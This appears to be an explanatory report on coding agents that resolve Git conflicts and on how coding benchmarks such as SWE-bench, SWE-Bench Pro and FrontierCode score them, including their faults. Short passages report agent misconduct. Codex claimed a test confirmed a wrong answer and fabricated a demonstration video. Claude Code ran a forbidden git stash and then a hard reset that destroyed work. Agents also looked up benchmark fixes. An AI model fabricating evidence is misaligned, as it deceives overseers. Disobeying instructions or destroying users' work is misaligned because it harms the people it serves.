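This is a sensible way to save maintainers from repeating work. It resembles Git's `rerere`, but it can also use a past resolution when the new conflict is only similar. It is a fairly easy test of the model, though, because the database probably already contained the answers to many of the conflicts. Levin, quoted by the Linux news site LWN, regards resolving a conflict as "the epitome of understanding code". He has a point about new conflicts, but a model can get by with much less understanding when someone has already resolved a close variant.

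Mark Brown, another kernel developer, thought the results would be hard to judge because Levin's test branches used newer code than the latest linux-next, so many differences between the two had nothing to do with the model. Brown suggested running LLMinus on the same inputs and picking out interesting cases. Levin replied on 23 December that he would compare the results after the Christmas break, once the next linux-next was out. The second version of LLMinus, on 11 January 2026, was still a request for comments. Its announcement included neither the comparison nor an accuracy figure.

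According to Brown, most of the work of adding branches to linux-next is usually in building and testing the result, not merging. Levin's answer in January was to build only once, after merging everything in a group, and to search back through the changes if the build failed. That takes less work than building after every merge, but a wrongly resolved conflict can go unnoticed until several more merges have been made on top of it.

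### What developers report

Some developers already let agents resolve conflicts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a well-known blog on AI tools, calls agents fluent in both basic and advanced Git in *Using Git with coding agents* (2026). When a pull or a rebase has gone wrong, he often uses the prompt "Sort out this git mess for me". In his experience, agents can deal with "the most Byzantine of merge conflicts", and he links to a session in which one repaired a cherry-pick that had stopped on a conflict. He also advises having automated tests, so that the agent can make sure they pass before it completes the merge.

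Others leave less for the model to decide. They first run a merge tool that parses the code and use a package manager to regenerate the files that list exact library versions. The agent handles most of what remains but asks a person about database migrations, because running them in the wrong order can break the database.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, had a much worse experience with a related task in 2025. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), he describes asking Codex to find the commit that introduced a bug. Developers often do this with `git bisect`, which repeatedly tests the commit in the middle of the suspect range and rules out half of the range. Luu had no test for the bug, so he gave Codex a range of dates instead. Codex named a commit outside the range, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, then a plausible one. When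 Luu asked for proof, Codex reported that a test had confirmed the answer.

Luu asked for a video, and Codex produced one in which the feature worked before the commit and failed after it. He then tried both versions by hand and found that the video was fabricated. Codex had made it in an artificial browser environment designed to show the bug, not in the real program.

Willison and Luu don't necessarily disagree. Willison's advice works when a project already has good tests, which give the agent an independent check on its work. Luu's project had no test for this bug, and the agent wrote its own evidence. Luu also finds that models write poor tests by default, so asking an agent to add tests after a difficult rebase may not help much.

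*Notes on Agentic Engineering* (2026), an engineer's collection of experiences with coding agents, describes using an agent to rebase a long-lived branch of 14 commits onto main in May 2026. A decision to "take ours" silently overwrote five coworkers' pull requests. Git uses "ours" for main during a rebase, and main presumably contained the coworkers' work, so the word here probably meant the engineer's own branch. Git doesn't treat this as an error, because taking one side in full is a valid way to resolve a conflict.

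In that case, the coworkers' commits should still exist somewhere in the repository's history. Uncommitted work is much easier to lose. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes to tracked files, and `git clean -f` deletes untracked ones. Neither the reflog nor `git rebase --abort` will bring them back. Users of coding agents have complained of losses like these. One described a session in which Claude Code ran `git stash` despite an instruction not to, then made bulk replacements across many files. When it restored the stashed changes, they conflicted with the replacements, and Claude Code finally ran a hard reset.

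Complaints of this kind are often anonymous and lack a full log, so it can be hard to tell what went wrong. In one bug report, a user blamed Claude Code for resetting a repository every ten minutes. Other developers suspected the user had scheduled the command and forgotten about it.

The precautions are fairly simple. Telling an agent never to run a command makes it less likely to do so, but having the harness block the command is safer. Developers can also commit their work before the agent starts, give it a separate copy of the repository, and withhold permission to overwrite shared branches.

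These reports don't show how often agents succeed. Luu's failure could be one in ten attempts or one in ten thousand, and Willison doesn't count the conflicts his agents have resolved or the resolutions that turned out to be wrong. People also tend to write about results that surprised them. Lost files are easy to notice, but a developer might well report a successful rebase without noticing that the agent had dropped the shop's rule about cancelled items.

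To measure how often agents resolve conflicts correctly, researchers would need to record every conflict that agents handled in a set of projects and check each resolution, including the ones that passed the tests. Ogenrwot and Businge's dataset can't supply this because it leaves out merged pull requests, and a pull request will often be merged after an agent resolves its conflict successfully.

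## How do coding benchmarks turn repository work into a score?

Reviewing every resolution by hand would take experts a lot of time. Most coding benchmarks avoid this by reusing changes developers have already finished, along with the tests those developers wrote. Their tasks are usually repository-level, meaning they require changes to an existing codebase, not just to one self-contained function.

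### From a past change to a test item

The raw material is a merged pull request that fixed a problem someone had reported. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the process of turning these into test items. It works like this:

1. Find a merged pull request that resolved a single issue, which is a written report of a bug or a request for a feature. The pull request must change tests as well as other code, and no more than 15 files.
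2. Split it into a test patch, containing the changes to test files, and a solution patch, containing everything else.
3. Restore the project to its state before the pull request and install whatever it needs to run.
4. Run the tests from the test patch, first without the solution patch and then with it. Keep the item only if at least one test fails at first, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and no passing test starts to fail.

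Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests, narrowed them to 153,400 candidates, and kept 21,336 items. Failed installations probably account for much of the loss. They had a language model write the installation instructions, which worked for at least one item in only 31% of the projects.

The agent receives the restored code and the text of the issue, but not the solution patch or the new tests. When the agent finishes, the benchmark's software runs those tests on the agent's code.

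Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the two kinds of test that most of these benchmarks use. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and should pass after the fix, so it checks whether the agent solved the problem. A pass-to-pass test passes on the original code and should still pass after the fix, so it checks whether the agent broke anything else. The agent resolves a task only if all tests of both kinds pass, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

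In an invented item from the online shop, the issue reads "Customers still pay for items they have cancelled." The `order_total` function in the restored `prices.py` adds tax but doesn't skip cancelled items. One agent changes the sum to skip them, as the shop's developer did. Another deletes an item from the order as soon as the customer cancels it. This also corrects the total, but it removes the item from the customer's order history, which is supposed to list cancelled items.

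| Hidden test | Kind | Original code | Items deleted from the order | Items skipped in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cancelled item adds nothing to the total | Fail-to-pass | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The total includes tax | Pass-to-pass | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The order history lists a cancelled item | Pass-to-pass | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Result | | | Not resolved | Resolved |

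The agent that deleted the items fixed the reported bug and passed two of the three tests, but it scores zero, the same as an agent that changed nothing. An agent that resolved 7 out of 10 such tasks would have a 70% resolve rate. The result also depends on which tests the project has. If nobody had written the order-history test, both patches would count as correct.

### SWE-bench and its successors

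SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, made this design standard. It has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that 850 of them come from the web framework Django.

Some issues are too vague to work from, and some tests reject correct fixes, so SWE-bench Verified (2024) keeps only 500 problems that people have checked. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, points out that most of these are simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

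Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team reported 65% with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness of 100 lines of Python. That November, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, a record according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. A table in R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% in June 2026. There is little room left for improvement, although contamination may have raised the scores. Mercor, an AI data company, reports 95.9% for Claude Fable 5 on the original benchmark but 78.7% on its own extended version.

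Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, designed SWE-Bench Pro (2025) to be harder. Its tasks come from projects in several programming languages, and the developers' fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Experts rewrote each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements, so that an agent has enough information without being told how to write the fix.

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks in three sets. The 731 public tasks and the 858 that Scale Labs holds back come from projects with strict open-source licences, which should discourage companies from training on their code. The other 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23% of the public tasks, while the best models were scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 solved 14.9% of the startup tasks.

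This benchmark didn't stay hard for long either. Mythos 5 reached 80.3% in June 2026, according to R&D World. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that collects published scores, lists 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Scores therefore rose from 23% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 93% about 15 months later. Some of this rise came from changes in how the developers ran the test.

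### Benchmarks that score other things

Terminal-Bench scores the final state of the machine an agent works on. The agent gets a command line and an instruction, such as to set up a web server, and tests then check whether the server works. This design would suit Git better than SWE-bench's, because a task could start with a half-finished rebase and the tests could inspect the branch as well as the files.

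Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* covers three parts of a developer's job that SWE-bench doesn't score separately. It has 124 tasks for understanding code, 90 for writing tests and 70 for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does.

In the first part, the agent answers questions about how a program behaves, such as exactly when a mail server will retry a delivery if the other side doesn't respond. The agent can build and run the program, but fails the task if it changes the code. A language model then grades the answer against a list of facts that experts wrote, 12.3 on average. One missing fact fails the whole task, just as one wrongly resolved conflict failed a whole merge in GitGoodBench. The best models passed about 30% of these tasks when Scale Labs published its first results, though their failed answers may still have included most of the facts.

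For the test-writing tasks, the agent writes tests for a feature that lacks them. When Scale Labs runs these tests, all of them must pass with the feature's code in place and fail once it is removed. This check is fairly crude. In the shop, a test that only created an invoice would fail without `invoice.py`, but it would still pass if the invoice left out the tax. A model therefore also checks that the tests cover a list of required cases. According to Scale Labs, the best models score under 45%. Test writing matters for rebasing because an agent often has to decide how to check its own resolution.

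*GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a project from GitHub and a job to do with it, such as colourising an old photograph or extracting data from a spreadsheet. Despite the benchmark's name, these jobs have little to do with Git. The 54 jobs took people 1.34 hours on average. The agent has to install the project, work out how to use it and produce the finished file. Ni and colleagues score the file itself, for instance by checking whether the extracted columns are accurate.

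The best combination in the paper's own experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness, passed 48.15% of the tasks. The paper also reports a later record of 62.96%, by Claude 3.5 in the RepoMaster harness. About 65% of failures came from setting up the software, often because two components needed incompatible versions of a third. SWE-bench agents mostly avoid this problem because the benchmark's developers have already installed everything. These models are old, and current ones may well do much better.

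Real-SWE uses private code that its developer, Specific Labs, licensed from companies. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) includes a task much like the shop's missing tax rate. A billing service is issuing every invoice without tax, and the agent has to fix it before Monday. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate for the buyer's address from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem and still issue the invoice.

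Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, running each combination eight times per task, or 80 times in total. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 31 successes (38.8%), followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI with 27 (33.8%). A lead of four runs is small, especially because repeating the same ten tasks gives little evidence of how either model would do on a new one.

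Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% on SWE-Bench Pro in Anthropic's own test, more than twice its score on Real-SWE. Unfamiliar code and shorter instructions may explain the difference. Specific Labs also chose Real-SWE's ten tasks and may have chosen unusually hard ones.

### Leading scores in 2026

The table gives a leading score for each benchmark with results from 2026 models, except SWE Atlas.

| Benchmark | Score | Model and effort | Harness, where stated | Date |
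|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | – | June 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, run by Anthropic | 93.0% | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | – | November 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, run by Scale AI | 61.5% | Muse Spark 1.1, extra high | mini-SWE-agent | September 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | Claude Mythos 5 | – | June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 43.5% | Claude Opus 5, maximum | – | Summer 2026 |
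| Real-SWE | 38.8% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | September 2026 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | November 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | – | November 2026 |

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 figure comes from R&D World, and the 3.0 figure from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which describes version 3.0 as a test of business workflows. The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, whose results table includes these newer coding tests but not SWE-Bench Pro, where a model that scores 93% has little room to improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% on FrontierSWE v2 and 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0.

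The gap of more than 30 points between the two SWE-Bench Pro rows doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is that much better than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, because different companies tested the two models. Scale AI, which runs every model in the same harness, measured 61.5% for Muse Spark 1.1. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, took that figure from Scale AI's ranking on 14 September, almost two months before Fable 5.2 came out. Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 itself, running it at maximum effort and averaging five trials. Combining scores from different testers can also put models in an odd order. OpenAI reported 58.6% for GPT-5.5, slightly less than the 59.1% that Scale AI measured for the older GPT-5.4.

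### How the set-up changes a score

Ni and colleagues measured the effect of the harness directly by running the same models in three of them. These are the shares of GitTaskBench tasks that four of the models passed:

| Model | Aider | SWE-Agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.85% | 10.19% | 14.82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.41% | 31.48% | 42.59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96% | 22.23% | 40.74% |
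| DeepSeek V3 | 16.67% | 12.04% | 26.85% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about three times as many tasks in OpenHands as in Aider. The ranking of the four models also changed. DeepSeek V3 came first in Aider but third in the other two harnesses, so a better harness doesn't raise every model's score by the same amount. Ni and colleagues think OpenHands did well because it runs code more reliably and explores more. OpenHands also used far more text, and running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in it cost nearly 300 times as much as in Aider.

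GPT-4o passed more tasks in OpenHands when Ni and colleagues let it take more steps or gave it more time for each. Something similar seems to have happened on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in SWE-Agent at launch, but 36.3% in a later ranking, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, which used the same harness with high effort, no cost limit and up to 250 turns. Scale AI calls these results initial. If they hold, GPT-5 gained 13 points without any improvement in the model, although a difference in effort may account for some of that.

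Limits can also differ within a single ranking. In July 2026, Scale Labs raised the step limit for newer models on SWE Atlas from 250 to 500. An older model that ran out of steps might have solved more tasks under the new limit.

More reasoning effort usually costs more, and the best setting depends on the model. ITPro reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the SWE-bench Verified score of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 while producing 76% fewer tokens. AI companies often publish results at maximum effort, but someone paying for a routine rebase might choose a lower setting.

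Researchers deal with these differences in two ways. Badertdinov and colleagues run every model in the same simple harness with the same prompts, as does the SWE-bench team in its default ranking. This makes the models easier to compare but can understate how well a model does with tools designed for it. Specific Labs instead tests most models in their developers' own harnesses, which is closer to how people use them but makes it impossible to tell whether the model or the harness is responsible for a score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* first used its own harness and added Claude Code and Codex in February 2026.

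### Why a high score says little about rebasing

SWE-bench and its successors score only the final code, not the commits that led to it. As in Git-Assistant's test, an agent that merged the shop's `invoices` branch would get the same score as one that rebased it, if the resulting files were the same. An agent would also get that score if it squashed everything into a single commit with the message "WIP", or if it left commit B' broken and repaired `invoice.py` only in C'. *DeepSWE v1.1*, an update to another coding benchmark, scores the code that an agent has committed, so the agent has to make a commit, but the score still depends on the code in it.

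The starting point is also simpler than in a rebase, because the agent gets one version of the project and nobody else changes it while the agent works. Epoch AI also deletes all the Git history after the date of the issue, because an agent could otherwise look up the developer's fix. That leaves no newer main branch to rebase onto. In the shop's history, writing commit A on top of E resembles a SWE-bench task, and the rebase becomes necessary only when a colleague adds F.

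Coding benchmarks test some of the skills needed for a rebase. An agent that can fix bugs across several files can probably find every use of `order_total` and notice that `invoice.py` still imports the old name. But its score doesn't directly show whether it knows which side of a conflict is "ours" during a rebase, can continue after Git stops, or would check before overwriting a shared branch.

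In a SWE-bench task, the developer's fix passes all the hidden tests, so an agent whose patch fails one of them has usually made a mistake. But during a rebase, some tests may be out of date, like the invoice test in commit C, and the agent has to recognise that it should change the test, not the code.

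## Can the benchmark scores be trusted?

A benchmark score can be too low because the hidden tests reject correct work, or too high because the model saw the answers in training, the tests miss wrong solutions, or the agent can look up the developer's fix. A benchmark can have faults of both kinds, so nobody can correct its score by adding or subtracting a few points.

### Tests that reject correct work

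OpenAI meant SWE-bench Verified to be free of this fault. It selected the 500 problems after having three experts review each of 1,699 from the original benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second check, which found that many faults remained.

The second check covered 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose them because o3, one of its own models, hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

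- 49 had tests that required a particular implementation, so other correct solutions failed;
- 26 had tests for behaviour that the problem description didn't mention;
- 7 had other faults.

In a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, from the maths library SymPy, the developer's pull request fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

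The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a model keeps failing are more likely to have faulty tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty. Choosing problems this way also left out any whose tests were so weak that o3 always passed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, Codex-based agents ran tests and inspected each project several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.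 OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

The two reviews aren't fully independent, because both started from the same 286 tasks. If the filter missed a faulty task, neither review could have found it.

Unlike the first audit, this one also looked for weak tests. The engineers judged these to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Models can gain points they haven't earned on some of the broken tasks, so the 30% is not the share of points that models unfairly lose.

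These audits are hard to reconcile with the highest scores. If 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were truly impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5's reported 95.5% means it failed only about 22 problems, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. SWE-Bench Pro has a similar discrepancy. If Claude Fable 5.2's 93.0% covers all 731 public tasks, it failed about 51, although the engineers found about 180 tasks with faults other than weak tests.

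OpenAI calls the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified "extremely difficult or impossible", so a good model may solve some of them, for instance by guessing a name that fits the project's conventions. The reviewers may also have been too strict. The remaining possibility is that the answers were in the models' training data.

OpenAI has a commercial interest here, because it sells models that companies compare on these benchmarks. When it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, its rival Anthropic held the record. But OpenAI had helped create the benchmark it was criticising, and anyone can check its examples because the problems are public.

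### Answers in the training data

OpenAI began to suspect contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one Django problem, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the description and the fix. GPT-5.2 produced another fix from a short piece of the description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word.

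This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI gives examples without saying what share of the problems each model could recall. It reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figures. GPT-5 also had the answers during the questioning and could have revealed them, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

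Knowing a project well isn't cheating. A developer who had used Django for years might also remember `edit_only`. But that knowledge wouldn't help the developer or the model with the online shop's private code. Scores from famous projects are therefore weaker evidence of how a model will do in an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. This makes contamination a less convincing explanation for Fable 5.2's high score, although OpenAI ran these checks months before that model came out.

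### Answers in the project's later history

An agent can also come across the developer's fix while it works, if its copy of the project includes later commits or if it can search the web. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks unaided, and one of them finds the developer's fix for a quarter of the rest. That model will score 70% and rank higher, although it is no better at writing code.

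The score is supposed to show whether the agent can write the fix itself, so it is a problem if the agent looks for an existing one. Outside a benchmark, looking for an existing fix is often sensible, and a developer who backports a change starts with one.

Epoch AI deals with this by deleting the later history before a run. Testers can also inspect the run afterwards. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that allows ordinary use of the internet but gives zero to any run that consulted a source containing the solution. Rankings then depend partly on how well the testers detect such runs. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, similarly reported that its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

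### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

Weak tests can miss bugs, and most tests don't check whether the code is easy to maintain. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to judge agents' patches from the benchmark. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (which produces documentation), and one maintains pytest (which runs tests).

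METR had maintainers review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches were for problems from a set of 95, about a fifth of the benchmark. Maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

METR found that maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported bug, and the tests missed these errors.

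Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They approved only 68%, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into a normalised rate of 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

| | Passed the tests | Approved by maintainers | Gap |
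|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, raw | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| Agents, normalised | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |
| Original human patches | 100% | 68% | – |

METR reports the gaps and the human figures, and the agents' approximate rates can be calculated from them. These rates cover all the agents' attempts, with patches that failed the tests counted as rejected.

The normalisation assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from an agent as one from a person. It also relies on only 47 human patches, so their true approval rate could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the normalised gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap is therefore real for these models, but its size is uncertain.

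The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so that figure may reflect an unusually strict reviewer. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing with newer models, and the evidence was weaker still when METR included only models that had set records.

The agents had no chance to respond to the reviews. METR took the agents' patches from benchmark runs that Epoch AI had already completed, so a request for changes counted as a failure even if the agent could have made the change quickly. Human contributors usually revise their work after getting comments and resubmit it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

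Some other conditions favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and it removed debugging files agents had left behind. But the maintainers couldn't run the tests or style checks they would normally use.

METR's check can't rule out OpenAI's estimate of how common faulty tests are, although the two seem to conflict. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. One might expect more if faulty tests were as common as OpenAI claims. But 27 problems is a small sample, METR didn't choose the patches at random, and the two groups looked at different sets of problems. A patch can also be wrong even when the tests are faulty.

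### Grading whether a patch could be merged

FrontierCode tries to measure directly whether maintainers would accept an agent's work, and it has results for much newer models. It was developed by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each.

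For every task, the maintainer lists the requirements for merging. Some are blockers, such as correct behaviour or leaving unrelated files alone, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. If a patch passes every blocker, its score also depends on less important qualities, such as readability.

The grading is designed to avoid both rejecting valid solutions and accepting bad ones. If an agent chooses a different function name from the one in the tests, a language model can adapt the tests to match, which should prevent failures like the one with `get_annotation`. Each task's author also tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to check that it is accepted.

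Some of the blockers are demanding. One task asks the agent to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The program prints exactly the same text, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the lines will end up in different places. The patch fails for this reason. In a real review, the maintainer would probably ask for a small correction, which the agent can't make here. (The same task's instructions tell the agent not to rebase.)

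When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version on 27 October, with larger changes to make and 43% more blockers. These are some of the scores, each at the model's best effort setting:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
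| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The 49.1% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 is higher than any of these version 2.0 scores.

The share of a model's patches that maintainers could merge is at least as high as its score, and probably higher. For example, a model would score 45.5% if half of its patches met every blocker and averaged 91%, and the other half scored zero.

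The new version also checks more often for work that the instructions imply but don't state. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one place and a similar place nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A rebase often requires such unstated work too, as with the shop's `invoice.py`.

Cognition doesn't report how human contributors score. Those scores would help, because METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged. Some of these changes fix mistakes that Cognition's reviewers found in the merged code, so FrontierCode may be stricter than the projects themselves.

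Cognition also has its own model in the table, SWE-2, which it trained starting from Kimi K3. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) used the model's score on version 1.1 to promote it. SWE-2 ranked third on that version and fell to fifth on the new one. But its lead over Kimi K3 stayed at about six points, so the gain from Cognition's training doesn't seem to have been limited to the older tasks. Both versions still reflect Cognition's idea of good code, which may be close to what it trained SWE-2 to write.

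Lu and colleagues also report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination.

### Possible repairs

New tasks are one way to deal with contamination. SWE-rebench's automated process can keep turning recent pull requests into test items, and a model can't have seen a fix that a developer wrote after the model's training ended. But the items need replacing regularly as newer models come out, and recent tests can be as faulty as old ones. Having three experts check each of SWE-rebench's 21,336 items, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, would take about 64,000 reviews.

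Another option is to use private code, as Real-SWE and part of SWE-Bench Pro do, but fewer people can then look for mistakes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered only the public tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the private ones are broken.

A benchmark can also combine public and private tasks. In MirrorCode, from Epoch AI and METR, agents recreate existing open-source programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that MirrorCode's developers published 22 of the 25 programs and kept three private. They don't think memorisation explains most of the results, but they can't rule out that it helps. Comparing scores on the public and private programs could give some indication of whether it does, though three programs are too few to settle the question. The three private programs are also open source, so a model may have seen their code anyway.

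Scores would also be easier to trust if testers published the agents' patches and a log of each run. METR could carry out its maintainer study because Epoch AI had kept the patches from earlier runs, and logs would let others check whether an agent had looked up the answer. Publishing this material would reveal private tasks, but testers could let an independent auditor inspect the tasks, patches and logs, then publish how many errors the auditor found that raised the score and how many that lowered it.

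## How reliable is reliable enough?

Even an accurate benchmark score is only an average. An agent that resolves 80% of tasks might solve the same 80% every time, or it might have an 80% chance on each task and fail different ones on each run. A developer can learn which jobs to give the first kind of agent, but the second might fail at any job.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures separate these cases. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others, then:

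- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

With p at 80% and five attempts, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. A benchmark averages these values over its tasks, so the result depends on how the agent's odds vary from task to task. All three agents below have an average success rate of 80%:

| The agent's odds | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 99.97% | 33% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 99.5% | 54% |
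| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) also point out, in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, that an average hides how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks. Raising a benchmark's average to the fifth power gives the lowest pass^5 consistent with that average. The true figure is higher whenever some tasks are easier for the agent than others.

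A high pass@k helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An agent might resolve the conflict in the shop's `prices.py` well in one of five attempts and keep both functions side by side in the other four. All five would pass the tests, so a person would still have to read them to find the good one.

According to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), most benchmarks for computer-use agents report results from single runs. One run per task is not enough to calculate pass@5 or pass^5.

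### Errors over a long rebase

Similar arithmetic applies to a single job with many steps. Suppose a rebase has ten conflicts and the agent resolves each one correctly 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets the whole rebase right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 99% per conflict, that rises to about 90%.

Tests can improve this if the agent gets a second try. Suppose they catch 80% of wrong resolutions and the agent may then retry once, again with a 95% chance of success. The chance that a step ends correctly is:

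0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

If an agent resolves each conflict correctly 98.8% of the time, it has about an 89% chance of getting ten in a row right. Nearly nine in ten of the resolutions that are still wrong pass the tests, so the agent has no reason to stop and ask for help.

Catching 80% of errors would be a good result for many projects. *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (Schesch, Featherman and colleagues, 2024) reports that tests ran 53% of the code on average in 100 randomly chosen Java projects, and a test can't catch a mistake in code it never runs. If tests caught only half of the errors, the agent would get the whole rebase right 77% of the time. The calculation also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, but an agent that misunderstood the purpose of a colleague's change may well misunderstand it again.

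The steps of a real rebase are rarely independent, and this can push the result either way:

- Conflicts differ in difficulty. If nine are certain to go well and the tenth is a coin toss, the average is still 95% per conflict, but the agent gets the whole rebase right only 50% of the time.
- Mistakes can cluster. If an agent botches every conflict in one rebase out of 20 and none in the other 19, it again averages 95% per conflict, but it also gets 95% of whole rebases right.
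- Each result feeds into the next step. After a mistake like the wrong function name in the shop's rebase, the agent may go back when a later test fails, or it may adapt the later commits to fit the mistake.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) similarly warns that, for repeated runs, pass^k equals the single-run pass rate raised to the power k only if the runs are independent. The 60% figure is therefore a rough guide. A direct measurement would require running whole rebases and checking the finished branches.

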